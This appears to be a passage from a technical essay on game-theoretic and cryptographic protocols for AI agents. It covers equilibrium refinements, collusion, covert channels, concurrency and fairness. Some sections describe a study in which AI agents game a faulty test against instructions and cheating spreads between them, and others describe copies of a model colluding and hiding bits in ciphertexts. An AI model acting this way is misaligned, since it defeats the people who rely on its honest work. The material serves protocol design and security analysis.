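Katz describes two criteria that game theorists use to choose among equilibria. The first rules out *weakly dominated* strategies, where some alternative is never worse and sometimes better. Always refusing is weakly dominated, since a buyer with a limit above 1/2 never loses by accepting and gains if the seller accepts too. The second criterion, *stability with respect to trembles*, requires a strategy to remain a best response even if the other players make mistakes with some small probability. Always refusing also fails this test, because the seller's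 agent might accept by mistake.

Both criteria favour honest trading here, but such criteria don't always favour the outcome players would like. In one of Katz's games, the first player picks a row and the second picks a column. Each cell lists the first player's payoff, then the second's.

| | $C'$ | $D'$ |
|---|---|---|
| $C$ | 10, 10 | 1, 1 |
| $D$ | 10, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both players would be happy with the equilibrium $(C, C')$, where each gets 10. But $D$ is never worse than $C$ for the first player, and it is better if the second player chooses $D'$. If the first player therefore chooses $D$, the second does best to choose $D'$, and each gets 2.

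A protocol can also add equilibria, because it lets the players talk to each other. Suppose the two trading agents begin by simultaneously sending each other a random bit. If the bits match, they trade honestly at the fixed price, and otherwise both refuse. Neither agent can change the odds by choosing its bit differently, and neither gains by accepting when the other refuses, so this is an equilibrium, with half the usual surplus on average. It has no direct counterpart in the game with the mediator, where the agents cannot toss a coin together. Halpern and Pass acknowledge that universal implementation does not exclude such additions.

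### Threats that nobody would carry out

A Nash equilibrium may depend on a threat that a player would not want to carry out. The definition allows this because the threat is never tested if nobody deviates. Such threats are impossible with Halpern and Pass's one-round mediator, but possible in a protocol with many rounds.

In Dodis and colleagues' protocol for games such as Chicken, one player learns its recommended move before the other. If it dislikes the recommendation, it can stop, leaving the other player without one. To deter this, the protocol has the other player choose the move that holds the player who stopped to the lowest possible payoff. Hubáček, Nielsen and Rosen point out in *Limits on the Power of Cryptographic Cheap Talk* that this punishment can also hurt the player who inflicts it, so a rational player may prefer not to.

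Game theorists usually exclude empty threats by requiring *subgame perfection*, meaning that the players' strategies must form an equilibrium after every possible sequence of moves, including sequences they never expect. Gradwohl, Livne and Rosen (2010), in *Sequential Rationality in Cryptographic Protocols*, explain why this is too strict for players with limited computing power. In their example, the first player picks a secret string $x$ and sends $f(x)$, where $f$ is one-to-one and one-way. The second player tries to guess $x$. For any particular message, some program has the right answer written into it, so a strategy that is optimal after every message would have to invert $f$ every time, which is infeasible.

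It is not enough to require good play after most messages, as a second version of the game shows:

- If both players send a string of zeros, each gets 2.
- If only one of them does, each loses 2.
- Otherwise, a correct guess earns the second player 1 and costs the first player 1, and a wrong guess does the reverse.

Suppose that both players choose at random among the strings other than all zeros. The first player earns almost 1, because the second player's guess is nearly always wrong. The first player doesn't switch to all zeros, because the second player would reply with some other string and both would lose 2. But if all zeros arrived, the second player would rather reply with all zeros and get 2. The first player should therefore send all zeros. A test that checks most messages, but not every one, misses this because the second player's threat concerns a single message.

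Gradwohl and colleagues propose *threat-free Nash equilibrium*, which excludes a pair of strategies if a player could gain by deviating when both players then continue without empty threats. The definition allows a poor reply to a deviation if a better reply would only hurt the deviator, since no player would deviate to provoke that better reply. They construct a protocol that meets this definition, but it can replace a mediator only when the outcome is a mixture of Nash equilibria and no other such mixture is better for both players. The definition covers two players who take turns and extends partially to simultaneous moves.

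The mediator in Chicken gives the players more than any fair mixture of Nash equilibria, so this protocol cannot replace it. Hubáček and colleagues found the exact condition for a cryptographic protocol to replace a mediator without empty threats. Whatever recommendation a player receives, they must expect at least as much from it as from their worst Nash equilibrium. In Chicken, a player's worst Nash equilibrium is the one where they yield and the other dares, which gives them 1. A player told to yield expects 2.5 and a player told to dare expects 5, so the condition holds. If one player stops the protocol, the other can credibly respond by daring.

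Other games fail the condition. Suppose a game's only Nash equilibrium pays each player 3, and a mediator could raise the average to 4 but would sometimes give a recommendation worth only 2. A player who receives this recommendation first does better by stopping the protocol, because the others' only credible response is to play the equilibrium, which pays 3. Hubáček and colleagues prove that infinitely many games have mediated outcomes that the players would prefer but that no cryptographic protocol can reach without an empty threat.

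Deposits can make a punishment credible in some of these cases. Hubáček and Yeo's *On Cryptographic Cheap Talk with Smart Contracts* describes a protocol in which both players deposit money into a program on a public blockchain. The program publicly assigns each player a move, and after the game each player reports whether the other made the assigned move. A player's report determines only whether the program returns or destroys the *other* player's deposit, so punishing a cheat costs the punisher nothing.

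In Chicken, the program could always tell both players to yield. The paper's formula then sets each deposit at 2. A player who dares instead gains 1 but loses the deposit, so both yield and earn 4, more than they earned with the original mediator. The method works only for pairs of moves where no other pair would help one player without hurting the other. It also lets a player threaten to destroy an honest partner's deposit unless the partner pays. Hubáček and Yeo show that the protocol is safe from such extortion if both players always get the same payoff and play only once, assuming players have verifiable identities and can go to court.

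### Threats that cost something to remember

When computation lowers a player's utility, it is harder to tell which threats are empty. A program may respond crudely to a deviation because a better response would make it more complex, and its owner may be right to accept the cruder response. Halpern and Pass (2019) address this in *Sequential Equilibrium in Computational Games* by treating the steps of a program as moves in a game. A program must then be optimal in each of its internal states, given what the player believes on reaching that state, even if it is never reached in equilibrium.

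The definition has two versions. In the *ex ante* version, players commit to a program before the game. In the *interim* version, they may replace it partway through. Suppose a program receives a 0 or a 1 with equal probability. A small program earns 2 on a 0 and 4 on a 1. A larger program earns 3 and 4, minus 0.75 for its extra states whichever input arrives. Before the input arrives, the small program has the higher expected payoff, 3 against 2.75. Once a 0 has arrived, the larger program does better, with 2.25 against 2. The small program therefore satisfies the ex ante version but not the interim version. An agent that can rewrite its own program during a negotiation has to satisfy the stricter interim version. The two versions agree if the choice of what to do in a state affects the deductions only in runs that reach that state.

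If every unused state lowers a player's utility, then every Nash equilibrium is also an ex ante sequential equilibrium. This is because players delete any state they never use, as in Rubinstein's repeated prisoner's dilemma, so they delete credible threats along with empty ones. In the graph isomorphism protocol, an honest prover never causes the verifier to reject, so a verifier whose utility falls with each state would do better by removing the check. The protocol would then no longer deter a cheating prover. Secure protocols contain many such checks, which is a further reason to measure computation coarsely when applying the equivalence theorem.

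The results can also depend on how a program's output translates into moves. Suppose that Alice can either end a game immediately, which gives both players 1, or let Bob choose whether both get 3 or both get 0. Bob's threat to choose 0 is empty. But if computation doesn't affect payoffs, Bob can use a program that chooses 0 without reading Alice's move. The program never reaches a state showing that Alice let Bob choose, so the equilibrium in which Alice ends the game counts as a sequential equilibrium. Lowering a player's payoff slightly for using states rules out this program. But if producing no output counts as choosing 0, two programs that do nothing are in equilibrium, with the same outcome. Halpern and Pass leave open which translation is right, and how working out beliefs should affect a player's payoff.

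### Reproducing the whole game

Izmalkov, Lepinski and Micali call it "quite weak" to require only that a protocol have an equilibrium equivalent to a given one. Their *Perfect Implementation* (2010) avoids both extra equilibria and empty threats by requiring much more. Every strategy with the mediator must correspond to exactly one strategy without it, with the same outcomes. No group of players may learn more than it would have with the mediator, and the work may increase by at most a constant factor. The two games then have the same equilibria.

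Their construction uses envelopes and a *verifiable mediator*, who performs only public actions that everyone can check. The players sit around a table and encode each bit of their input in five sealed envelopes, which contain the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 for a 0 and 1, 2, 4, 5, 3 for a 1. The mediator then computes on the sealed envelopes. One basic step turns a hidden ordering of the five numbers into its inverse:

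1. The mediator puts each of the five secret envelopes into a larger envelope, together with a new envelope. The new envelopes contain the numbers 1 to 5 in order.
2. A machine like the ones used for bingo shuffles the five larger envelopes.
3. The mediator opens the larger envelopes and then the secret ones. Because of the shuffle, the numbers appear in a completely random order and reveal nothing.
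4. The mediator rearranges the five envelopes that are still sealed by undoing the order that has just appeared. They now contain the inverse of the secret ordering.

The mediator can combine such steps to compute any function, using at most 309 envelope operations for each elementary bit operation, and then open the result. A calculation with 100 bit operations would take up to about 31,000 envelope operations. This is slow, but a naive scheme that prepares an envelope for every possible pair of inputs would need $2^{300}$ envelopes for two 150-bit inputs.

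The players hand in their envelopes simultaneously and then do nothing more, so they have no later moves to threaten each other with and no chance to signal to each other. If a player fills its envelopes incorrectly, the mediator can detect this without revealing anyone else's input, and the designer can then fine that player.

But everyone has to be in the same room to see that nobody secretly opens an envelope. *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators* (2007), by Abraham, Dolev and Halpern, points out that standard computational and systems assumptions are not enough to build these envelopes and ballot boxes, so two AI agents that only exchange messages can't use this construction.

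### Attackers who profit from computing

The equivalence theorem covers only monotone games, in which extra computing alone never benefits a player. An agent whose operator has prepaid for its computing meets this condition, because it can be indifferent to how much it computes. An agent that computes more to get a better price also meets it, because the benefit comes from a change in its output.

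The condition excludes an attacker that values computation for its own sake. Suppose an attack uses 100 units of computing, the attacker values each unit at 0.001, and a simulator produces the same view with 40 units. The simulation is worth 0.06 less to the attacker than the attack, so a profitable attack need not yield a profitable deviation with the mediator. The attacker could make up the difference by adding 60 units of pointless work to the simulation, but it could also add pointless work to honest use of the mediator, so honesty may not be an equilibrium even with the mediator.

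Some attackers of this kind want something the computation produces, such as training data from the negotiation. A designer can put them back in the class by counting that data as part of their output. The simulator can reproduce any data that depends only on the attacker's view, so the usual argument applies again.

Monotonicity restricts only how a coalition's payoff depends on its own costs. An attacker may still profit from raising its opponent's costs, for example by sending messages that take a long time to process. The theorem rules out this attack by separately requiring the honest program to cost the same in every view. A seller's agent that computes for longer on longer messages violates that condition. The buyer's agent could then make the negotiation too costly for the seller even if the protocol is secure, because the comparison between real and ideal executions covers the honest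 parties' outputs but not their computational costs.

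## Does the guarantee survive collusion and repeated use?

Suppose ten agents bid in an auction and three of them work for the same company. The equivalence theorem can treat these three as one player, with one payoff and one computing cost. Halpern and Pass allow that cost to be lower than the sum of the three agents' costs, because the agents share a computation, or higher, because running a large group adds to it.

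The theorem then applies to one group at a time, assuming each player outside it follows the protocol independently. If the coalition set $\mathcal Z$ contains only single bidders and pairs, the theorem doesn't cover the company's three agents acting together.

The guarantee also doesn't cover two rival groups that deviate at the same time. Suppose five agents each hold a share of a secret, and any three shares reveal it. No pair can learn the secret while the other three agents follow the protocol. But if agents 1 and 2 publish one of their shares, agents 3 and 4 have the three they need. If the designer added the group of all four to $\mathcal Z$ and found a protocol that withstands it, the simulator would control all four agents and could pass information between the rivals. Its existence therefore would not show that each pair learns only what it could have learned separately.

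The attacker must also choose its victims before the run starts. Suppose a protocol draws nine of 1,000 agents at random and splits a secret among them so that recovering it requires all nine shares. An attacker that took over 100 agents beforehand controls all nine with probability below one in a billion. An attacker that waits for the draw has to take over only those nine. Halpern and Pass's definition doesn't cover attackers that wait, which matters if a message can hijack an AI agent during a run.

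### Groups that can talk

*Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory* (Abraham, Dolev and colleagues, 2006) uses a different notion, *k-resilient equilibrium*. An equilibrium is $k$-resilient if no group of up to $k$ players can benefit even one of its members by deviating together. Deviations that help only one member count because that member may have hijacked the others' computers, or may threaten or pay them.

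For example, suppose two bidders can deviate together so that one gains 3 and the other loses 1. Robert Aumann's older notion of strong equilibrium allows this deviation, because it rules out only those that benefit everyone in the group. Halpern and Pass can express this notion by setting the group's payoff to the smallest gain of any member ($-1$). Setting it to the largest gain (3) expresses the stricter notion, which rules out deviations that benefit any member. If both bidders have the same owner, the sum of the gains (2) is the natural choice.

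If even one pair of players can gain by deviating together, an equilibrium is not 2-resilient, and a protocol that preserves only 2-resilient equilibria then provides no guarantee for any player. Universal implementation still guarantees that any listed group with no reason to deviate when the mediator is used has no reason to deviate when the protocol replaces it.

The size of the coalition a protocol can withstand depends on what the designer can rely on. *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators* gives the number of players needed to replace a mediator when up to $k$ players may collude for profit and up to $t$ others may do anything. The last column shows the minimum number of players for $k = 2$ and $t = 1$.

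| What the designer can rely on | Players must exceed | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Private channels | $3k+3t$ | 10 |
| Known payoffs and a punishment that hurts any deviator | $2k+3t$ | 8 |
| Broadcast, with a small error | $2k+2t$ | 7 |
| Cryptography, with a small error | $k+3t$ | 6 |
| Cryptography and registered public keys, with a small error | $k+t$ | 4 |

Colluders can also do more if they can talk during the game, as a simplified version of the paper's four-player example shows. Players 1 and 2 each hold a random bit. Players 3 and 4 can each pass, which earns 1, or guess player 1's bit, which earns 5 if right and loses 5 if wrong. Players 1 and 2 each earn the same as player 3 if player 2's bit is 0, and the same as player 4 if it is 1.

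A blind guess earns 0 on average, so without communication everyone passes and earns 1. If player 1 can send its bit to player 3, player 3 guesses correctly and earns 5. Players 1 and 2 then earn 5 or 1 with equal probability, an average of 3, so one bit of communication is enough to break the equilibrium in which everyone passes.

Halpern and Pass let the members of a group talk freely to each other, both when there is a mediator and when the protocol replaces it. Players 1, 2 and 3 would therefore already deviate with the mediator, so the theorem gives no guarantee about them. This is a sensible model of attackers who have their own channels, but it doesn't help a designer who wants to stop the players from communicating.

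### A channel inside the protocol

If the designer lets each player communicate only with the mediator, everyone passes. But if a secure protocol then replaces the mediator, player 1 can use the protocol's messages to communicate with player 3.

Secure protocols need randomness, so a message such as an encryption has many valid forms. Player 1 can leak a secret bit to a colluder by encrypting the prescribed content repeatedly until the first bit of the ciphertext equals the secret bit, which takes two attempts on average, and sending that version. Nobody can tell that player 1 selected it. Ten such messages carry ten bits, enough to reveal a price limit between 0 and 1,023. The security proof does not rule out this channel because it uses a single simulator for all the colluders, and that simulator can pass the bits between them itself.

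Lepinksi, Micali and shelat (2005), in *Collusion-Free Protocols*, compare the protocol with a stricter ideal execution, in which each player sits in a cage and can communicate only with the mediator. They face an apparent paradox, since every secure protocol needs randomness, and randomness lets players hide messages that no one can detect. They resolve it by splitting the protocol into two phases:

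1. Before the game begins, the players generate all the randomness they will need, using public announcements and sealed envelopes. They may hide signals here, but they have no cards or other private information to reveal yet.
2. During the game, each player's program is deterministic. For any action the player chooses, the honest players accept exactly one message, along with a zero-knowledge proof that has only one valid form.

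The envelopes deliver unpredictable strings that become part of each player's secret key. Without them, a player could tell an accomplice its key in advance, and the accomplice could then read secrets from the player's proofs.

The method works for games that have finitely many players and stages and in which everyone sees every action. Lepinski and colleagues prove that both conditions are necessary. Poker qualifies if everyone sees which cards a player replaces, but not if the others see only how many. The method also needs some kind of physically private channel. Even then, players can signal through the timing of their messages, or through their actions in the game, which the mediator would also pass on.

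Agents that only exchange messages cannot use envelopes. *Collusion Preserving Computation* (Alwen, 2011) describes an alternative in which all messages pass through a central hub. The players trust the hub to prevent colluders from communicating and to treat everyone fairly, but not to keep secrets or compute correctly. If the hub misbehaves, colluders can communicate, but the protocol still provides ordinary security. A marketplace that relays every message between agents could serve as the hub, as long as the agents have no other way to communicate, such as a shared editable web page.

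A protocol that gives isolated players no way to communicate may still let players with a limited outside channel communicate more than that channel can carry. In Alwen's example, player 1 can leave a message of $2\lambda$ bits with the hub and receive a random code of $\lambda$ bits. The hub gives the message to player 2 if player 2 enters the code. For $\lambda = 128$, isolated players cannot communicate this way, because player 2 would have to guess the code. But if they can exchange 128 bits elsewhere, player 1 can send the code and player 2 can use it to collect the 256-bit message. Alwen therefore proposes *collusion preservation*, which requires that the protocol add nothing to what the players could communicate to each other using the mediator and their outside channels.

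### When the agents are copies

Abraham and colleagues consider it reasonable to limit $k$ because large coalitions are hard to form and coordinate. This argument is less convincing for AI agents that are copies of one model, because the same flaw or line of reasoning can lead all of them to deviate without coordinating.

Suppose a protocol for ten agents is secure as long as at most three deviate, and each agent deviates with probability 5 percent. If they deviate independently, four or more deviate in about 1 run in 1,000. If they are copies that always make the same choice, all ten deviate in 1 run in 20.

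Copies can also collude without exchanging messages. Suppose two copies of an agent bid for an item worth 10 to each, and the higher bidder wins and pays the lower bid. Both bidding 10 is a Nash equilibrium, but then both earn nothing. An agent that expects its copy to make the same choice might bid 0, since with a random tie-break each would earn 5 on average. Nash equilibrium doesn't rule out this reasoning, because it requires only that no player can gain by deviating alone. Collusion-free protocols don't prevent it either, since the copies don't need to communicate.

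Agents may also pick up deviations from each other. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer. An honest agent could fail that test or report it. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass it, and Vaid counted agents that did so as cheating. In 14 of the 17 experiments, all the agents were copies of one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna.

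Only 7 percent of these agents cheated when they worked alone. In other experiments, they could read a record of their teammates' code, with each submission labelled as accepted or rejected. Adding one accepted cheat to an otherwise honest record raised the cheating rate from 44 to 96 percent. The 44 percent baseline was already high, probably because the agents had been told that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Rejecting cheats gave only partial protection. When an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 59 of the 172 agents that saw a cheat in the record cheated too.

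Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each network with one planted cheater. Every agent saw the code of six neighbours, without labels. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11 to 30 percent over three rounds. Overall, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. Imitation may not explain all of this, because in a separate experiment 14 percent of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the test, and none cheated when shown an empty record.

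These results are good evidence against treating agents that can see each other's work as independent. They are weaker evidence about copies in particular, because Vaid did not compare teams of copies with mixed teams, and the agents influenced each other through what they read. The agents also had no computing costs to weigh, and honest work could not pass the faulty test, whereas an honest program can complete a well-designed protocol. Rates also differ between models, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

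A cautious designer can list all copies of a model as one group in $\mathcal Z$. This covers every kind of correlated deviation but requires much more of the protocol. If nine of ten agents are copies, then $k = 9$, and a protocol still exists only in the two rows of the table that rely on cryptography. If the copies would gain by colluding even when the mediator is present, as the two bidders would, the equilibrium result does not protect against them.

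### Running the protocol again

An attacker may carry information from one run into the next. Suppose a very powerful prover ends every run by giving the solution to a puzzle that no feasible program can solve or check, and reveals its secret to anyone who begins a run with that solution. One run is harmless, because a simulator can write a random string in place of the solution. But in the second run, the attacker can present the solution and get the secret.

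Cryptographers exclude such protocols by giving the attacker an *auxiliary input*, which stands for anything it already knows, and requiring a simulator that works with the same input. Here, a simulator given the solution still can't produce the secret, so the protocol fails the test. With this requirement, a designer can usually prove that a protocol stays secure over several consecutive runs by replacing them with simulations one at a time. The errors add up, so an error that allows an expected gain of 1 dollar per run allows an expected gain of 10,000 dollars over 10,000 runs.

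Repetition can also change whether agents want to be honest with the mediator. Suppose a mediator offers a buyer an item at 50 dollars today, and tomorrow offers another at 65 if the buyer accepted or 35 if it refused. A buyer willing to pay up to 70 dollars for each item gains $20 + 5 = 25$ dollars by accepting both offers, but 35 by refusing today's and accepting tomorrow's. The buyer therefore does better by refusing today's offer, even though honest acceptance would be its best choice if there were no second sale.

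### Running many sessions at once

Overlapping sessions allow attacks that a proof for a single session doesn't cover. Suppose two overlapping auctions seal bids the same way. An attacker copies a rival's sealed bid from one auction and submits it as its own in the other. When the rival opens the bid, the attacker copies the opening too. The attacker has matched a bid it couldn't read, whereas a mediator would have required it to name a number.

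Overlapping sessions can also make simulation very slow. When the simulator for the graph isomorphism proof guesses wrong, it resets the attacker. If the attacker starts a second session in the middle of the first, the simulator may have to repeat the second session after each reset. With two attempts per session, ten nested sessions can take $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ attempts, and 40 can take about a trillion.

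Chung, Lin and Pass review ways around this in *Constant-Round Concurrent Zero Knowledge From P-Certificates*. Simulators that treat the attacker as a black box can handle any number of sessions only if the number of rounds grows roughly with the logarithm of the input length. The designer can instead fix the maximum number of sessions in advance, but in one such protocol the messages get longer as that maximum rises. The paper's own protocol uses a fixed number of rounds for any number of sessions. It assumes that there are short certificates that let anyone quickly check the result of a long computation. The simulator can then reuse a certificate in several sessions instead of repeating the work of generating it.

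Ran Canetti's *universal composability* is a stricter definition that covers all such combinations. It replaces the distinguisher with an *environment*, which can represent any other protocols running at the same time. The environment supplies the honest parties' inputs, receives their outputs and communicates with the attacker throughout the run. A protocol that meets this definition can replace the mediator inside any larger system.

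The simulator can't reset the environment, so it needs some other advantage over a real attacker. If it could extract an honest party's input from ordinary messages alone, a real attacker could do the same. For most useful tasks, two parties who distrust each other therefore need a trusted set-up, such as a public random string or a registry of public keys. In a proof with a public string, the simulator typically generates the string itself, along with a secret that helps it fake messages. Real parties can't do this, so such a simulator doesn't give them deniability.

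The set-up moves trust from the mediator to whoever generates the string or runs the registry. Laur (*Cryptographic Protocol Design*, 2008) considers it irrational to insist on universal composability whatever the drawbacks, and recommends efficient protocols with as few restrictions on their use as possible. A marketplace that can make its agents finish one session before starting the next may not need universal composability.

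The equilibrium statement does not automatically hold when sessions are combined. If 200 sessions start together, the designer can treat them as one large protocol that replaces a mediator performing all 200 calculations. The equivalence theorem applies to this large protocol if it meets the theorem's conditions, but the protocol needs its own simulator, precision and error. The theorem works in both directions, so if an attack across sessions has no sufficiently precise simulator, there is a game in which the equilibrium fails, even if each session is secure separately. Universal composability provides a simulator for the combination but requires only that it run in polynomial time, which may be too slow to preserve the equilibrium.

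If agents choose later inputs after seeing earlier results, the mediator has to respond more than once, and Halpern and Pass's theorem for one-round mediators no longer applies. They suggest that penalizing message delays might make concurrent sessions easier to protect, but leave this open.

### One computation, many targets

Even if the simulators combine perfectly, an attacker may be able to reuse one computation across many sessions. Suppose breaking a public key takes $100,000 of computing, and each target using the key is worth $1,000 to the attacker.

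| Targets | Winnings ($) | Computing cost ($) | Profit ($) | Cost per target ($) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 100,000 | −99,000 | 100,000 |
| 100 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 200 | 200,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 500 |

A designer who analyses one target at a time would enter a cost of $100,000 in the complexity function and conclude that nobody will attack. If the attacker shares the computation across 200 targets, the cost per target falls to $500, which has the same effect on each game as making the attack 200 times faster. If honest play earns the attacker nothing, it remains the attacker's best choice in the one-target game only for speedups of up to a factor of 100.

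The same mistake can lead a designer to choose too short a key. If a rational attacker would spend at most 1,000 dollars on a single target, a key that withstands 50,000 dollars' worth of computing is strong enough to protect that target alone. But if the same computation unlocks 200 such targets, the attacker would spend up to 200,000 dollars on it. The designer should therefore add up the value of everything that one computation could unlock.

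Giving each target its own key can make the attack unprofitable again. If the attacker has to start over for each target, attacking all 200 costs 20 million dollars and still brings in only 200,000. But if the attacker spent the 100,000 dollars finding a message that misleads a particular AI model, separate keys would not help, because the same message may work on every copy of that model.

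## What is gained by assuming that the attacker is rational?

Halpern and Pass concede that assuming rational attackers makes a protocol no easier to design if it has to work in every game that the equivalence theorem covers. But a designer often knows something about the players' payoffs, for example that the players fear punishment, dislike computing, or don't mind revealing part of their inputs. A protocol that has to work only for those payoffs can be simpler or faster, and can sometimes do what is otherwise impossible.

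### Catching cheats often enough

Suppose that payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and that honest players earn $\beta$. A player caught cheating earns only $\alpha$, which is less than $\beta$, because the other player can punish it, for instance by refusing to trade with it again. A cheat who escapes earns at most 1. If the protocol exposes cheating with probability $q$, cheating earns at most $(1-q)\cdot 1 + q\alpha$ on average. This is no more than $\beta$ as long as

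$$q \ \ge\ \frac{1-\beta}{1-\alpha}.$$

| Honest payoff $\beta$ | Payoff when caught $\alpha$ | Required probability of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0 | 10% |
| 0.50 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 83% |
| 0.50 | 0.45 | 91% |

When honest players already earn 0.9, the protocol only has to catch one cheat in ten, because cheating can add so little to their payoff. When the punishment takes away only a tenth of the honest payoff, the protocol has to catch nearly every cheat.

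Protocols that catch cheating with a fixed probability are more efficient than protocols that make it impossible. *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (Aumann and Lindell, 2010) defines security for such protocols. The simulator may fail with some probability, but the honest parties must detect cheating with at least a fixed fraction of that probability, called the *deterrence factor*. The requirement depends on the probability of failure because an attacker who cheats in one run out of 100 can be caught only in that run. With a deterrence factor of 1/2, the honest parties catch this attacker in at least one run out of 200.

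Aumann and Lindell's two-party protocol builds on Andrew Yao's classic protocol, which is secure only if both parties follow their instructions. In Yao's protocol, a sender encrypts a circuit that computes the function, and a receiver evaluates it without seeing the intermediate values. A dishonest sender could encrypt a different circuit. Aumann and Lindell therefore have the sender prepare $\ell$ encrypted copies of the circuit. The receiver picks one at random to use and makes the sender open all the others, so a single bad copy goes undetected with probability $1/\ell$.

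The sender could also tamper with the step that gives the receiver the keys for its input, and learn an input bit from whether the receiver then stops. To prevent this, the protocol splits each bit into $m$ random shares. The deterrence factor is

$$\left(1-\tfrac{1}{\ell}\right)\left(1-2^{\,1-m}\right).$$

With $\ell = m = 3$ this is $\tfrac23\cdot\tfrac34 = \tfrac12$, which is enough for a game with $\beta = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0$. If $\alpha$ is 0.4, the designer needs $\ell = m = 7$, which gives 0.84. Communication grows in proportion to $\ell$, ignoring constant factors. One of the best protocols of the time against arbitrary attackers had a factor of at least 680 instead of $\ell$. Later work has greatly reduced the communication needed for full security, so the difference is smaller today.

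An attacker who cheats undetected may learn the other party's whole input. What an attacker learns when caught depends on which of Aumann and Lindell's three formulations the protocol meets. In the strongest, the attacker learns nothing, but in a weaker one it still gets the honest parties' inputs. Under the weaker formulation, the designer has to include the value of the stolen inputs in $\alpha$, which raises the required probability of detection.

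The protocol also has to specify what counts as evidence. If an agent is supposed to send a random bit but always sends 1, no single run proves that it deviated, since an honest agent would send 1 half the time.

### Removing the last small errors

A penalty for writing new programs can turn an ε-Nash equilibrium into an exact Nash equilibrium. Halpern and Pass add that a player who does nothing needs no such penalty, because a player never gains by doing nothing in the standard protocols.

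The error can also disappear if players strictly prefer to compute less. Halpern and Pass suggest counting how often a program evaluates a cryptographic function, and comparing the cost of further evaluations with what the attacker might win from them. Suppose a key protects a million dollars and each guess costs $10^{-15}$ dollars. With a 70-bit key, a single guess wins only about $8.5 \times 10^{-16}$ dollars on average, so it loses money. But an attacker who tries the keys one after another and stops at the right one spends about 590,000 dollars on average and makes a profit. The designer therefore has to consider whole attacks as well as single guesses, and needs a 71-bit key.

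*Economic Security of VDF-Based Randomness Beacons* (2026) applies the same idea to services that publish random numbers. These services derive each number by a deliberately slow calculation to keep anyone from learning it early. In the paper, a service is economically secure if computing a number early would cost an attacker more than knowing it early is worth.

### Making it worthwhile to finish

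Richard Cleve proved in 1986 that two parties generally can't guarantee fairness, meaning that either both get their output or neither does. Halpern and Pass avoid this problem by extending the punishment that Dodis and colleagues use in games such as Chicken. The players run any protocol that is secure except that a player can stop early, and if one stops, the other punishes them. Everyone can see when a player stops, so the probability of detection is 1.

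The punishment must be worse for a player than its worst possible output, not just the average one. Suppose a player's output is equally likely to be worth 0.9 or 0.1 to it, so honest play earns 0.5 on average, and a punished player gets 0.3. If the player stops whenever it sees the bad output, it gets 0.9 or 0.3 with equal probability. That averages 0.6, which is more than honest play earns.

With more players, punishment may not work. Katz points out that if one of three players can halt a protocol without being identified, the other two don't know whom to punish. Even when they do know, punishing one member of a coalition may benefit another.

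Fairness can also depend on players wanting to avoid computation. In a *gradual-release* protocol, the players reveal their outputs bit by bit. If one stops, the other can finish the calculation alone in, say, twice the time that the first would need. A player that stops therefore has to do work that it could have avoided by continuing. Halpern and Pass note that this incentive fails if a player is willing to give up its own output to make the other compute for a long time.

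Asharov, Canetti and Hazay, in *Towards a Game Theoretic View of Secure Computation*, also study two-party protocols in which the only possible deviation is to stop early. They choose payoffs to match one security property at a time instead of considering a whole class of games. They prove that a protocol for a deterministic function has the property exactly when never stopping early is a computational Nash equilibrium under those payoffs.

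In their game for privacy, a player holds one of two equally likely inputs, both of which lead to the same output, and loses 1 if the other player guesses which one. A player who refuses to take part loses 1/2 on average, because the other can only guess blindly. Taking part is worthwhile only if the messages don't noticeably improve the other player's guess. This game penalizes the player whose secret is learned, whereas the games in Halpern and Pass's proof reward the player who learns it. In the game for correctness, a player gets 1 for the right output or for not taking part, and 0 for a wrong output.

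In the fairness game, a player gets 1 if it alone outputs the right answer, −1 if only the other player does, and 0 otherwise. Asharov and colleagues prove that no protocol can be fair in this sense if it gives the players the right answer more than half the time. They also give a fair protocol for exactly one half, in which both players are right or both are wrong.

According to Groce and Katz in *Fair Computation with Rational Players*, this apparent obstacle to rational fairness comes from the choice of payoffs. Suppose each player holds a random bit and both want to know whether the bits differ. With a mediator, both learn the answer and get a payoff of 0. If both guess instead, each is right half the time, and the average payoff is also 0. The players therefore have no reason to use even a perfectly fair mediator, let alone a protocol.

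Now let each player get 1/2 when both are right. Honest use of the mediator then earns 1/2, while refusing to take part and guessing earns

$$\tfrac14\cdot\tfrac12 + \tfrac14\cdot 1 + \tfrac14\cdot(-1) + \tfrac14\cdot 0 = \tfrac18.$$

Groce and Katz prove that a fair protocol exists whenever, as here, honest use of the mediator is strictly better for each player than any alternative. Following the protocol is a computational Nash equilibrium, even if players may deviate in any way they like. The result assumes that secure two-party computation is possible, and that the designer knows the payoffs and the probabilities of the inputs. The protocol works as follows:

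1. The players run a secure computation that secretly chooses a round, $i^*$. Each round has probability $p$ of being chosen if no earlier one was.
2. The same computation prepares a value for each player in every round. Before round $i^*$ the values are random guesses, and from then on they are the true answer. It splits each value into two shares and gives one to each player.
3. In each round, the players take turns to send the share that reveals the other's value.
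4. If one player stops, the other outputs the last value it received.

A player who stops in round $i^*$ can learn the answer and leave the other with a guess, but neither player can tell which round that is. Suppose $p = 0.2$ and the player who receives its value first stops in the first round. With probability 0.2 it has the true answer and earns 0.75 on average, because the other player's guess is right half the time. Otherwise it earns 0.125. Its average is therefore 0.25, half of the 0.5 it earns by finishing. If the protocol runs for 100 rounds, the probability that the true answer never appears is about two in ten billion.

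### Charging for each agent the attacker takes over

An agent's owner may also worry about an outsider who hijacks agents. In *Rational Protocol Design*, Garay, Katz and colleagues model this as a game between a designer, who publishes a protocol, and an attacker, who then chooses how to attack it. Agents that the attacker doesn't control follow their instructions.

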